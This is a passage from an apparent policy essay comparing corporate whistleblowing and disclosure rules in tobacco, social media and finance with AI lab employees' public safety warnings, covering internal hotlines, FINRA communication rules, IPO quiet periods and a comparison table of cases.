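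A third study supports the idea that many internal complaints can be a healthy sign, as they can be at a nuclear plant. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million staff reports to internal hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. But companies that encourage reporting may simply be better managed in other ways.

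All this research concerns an area with detailed rules, where an accountant who sees invented revenue can point to the entry in the books and the standard it breaks. Officials therefore shouldn't expect AI lab employees' forecasts of extinction to have the effects these studies measured.

### When a firm answers for what its staff say

Finance also has rules about what staff may say in public. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority requires brokerage firms in the United States to keep their communications with customers fair and balanced. A senior employee must usually approve an advertisement or a fixed web page before the firm uses it, but the firm can review live exchanges on social media afterwards. The firm must also keep records of business communications, though it generally doesn't have to monitor employees' posts that are unrelated to the business.

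A firm can be held responsible for what an employee says in a private capacity. In 2021 Massachusetts regulators fined an arm of the insurer MassMutual $4 million, partly for failing to supervise Keith Gill, an employee who had posted hundreds of hours of videos about investing under the name Roaring Kitty. Gill's enthusiasm for the retailer GameStop had helped make its shares famous. MassMutual said it hadn't known about the videos.

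A similar rule for AI labs could make them responsible for safety claims that staff make to customers. If the rule covered everything an engineer wrote about AI, it would have the same drawback as message discipline.

Other limits apply when a company first sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not offer its shares before it files a registration statement with the SEC, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After the company files, its written offers must meet the requirements for a prospectus, the document that describes the company and its risks to investors. Lawyers therefore tell companies to say little during this time, known as the quiet period. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's shares went on sale. Google added the interview to its prospectus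 and warned that it might have to buy back shares if a court found that the interview had violated the Act.

Anthropic was probably already subject to these limits in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger and other researchers publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, because the company was preparing to sell shares. These researchers spoke anyway, but colleagues whose lawyers advised caution may have stayed quiet. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was also considering a listing. OpenAI's staff would face the same limits once the company began preparing an offering.

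Going public can also make a lab's claims easier to test. Since its shares began trading in November, Anthropic has had to avoid misleading investors about anything important to the business, which could include serious safety problems. An employee who finds an internal test that contradicts what the company told investors can take it to the SEC, and no contract may stop them. The prospectus could give such an employee a formal statement to compare with the company's own records, as the 1994 testimony did for Wigand.

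### Comparing the cases

| | Documents | Sworn denial | Identifiable victims | Authority with power | Time to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Decades of internal papers | Yes, but partly worded as belief | Smokers with known diseases, and states that paid for their care | State attorneys general; the FDA only from 2009 | Four years from the leak to the states' main settlement |
| Facebook in the US | Tens of thousands of pages | No flat denial of harm | Teenagers, though the cause of harm is disputed | State attorneys general | Two years to the states' lawsuits |
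| Facebook in the UK and EU | The same pages | No | The same | Regulators, under laws already in draft | One year in the EU and two in the UK |
| Financial fraud | Usually accounting records | Often signed accounts | Investors with measurable losses | The SEC and the Justice Department | Varies, but shorter when a whistleblower is involved |

Among the AI cases, OpenAI's exit papers are closest to the tobacco pattern, because reporters had the documents and the company changed course within days. Coxon's warning fits less well. It came with no documents, did not contradict any denial made under oath, identified no victims, and had not led to a federal law three months later.
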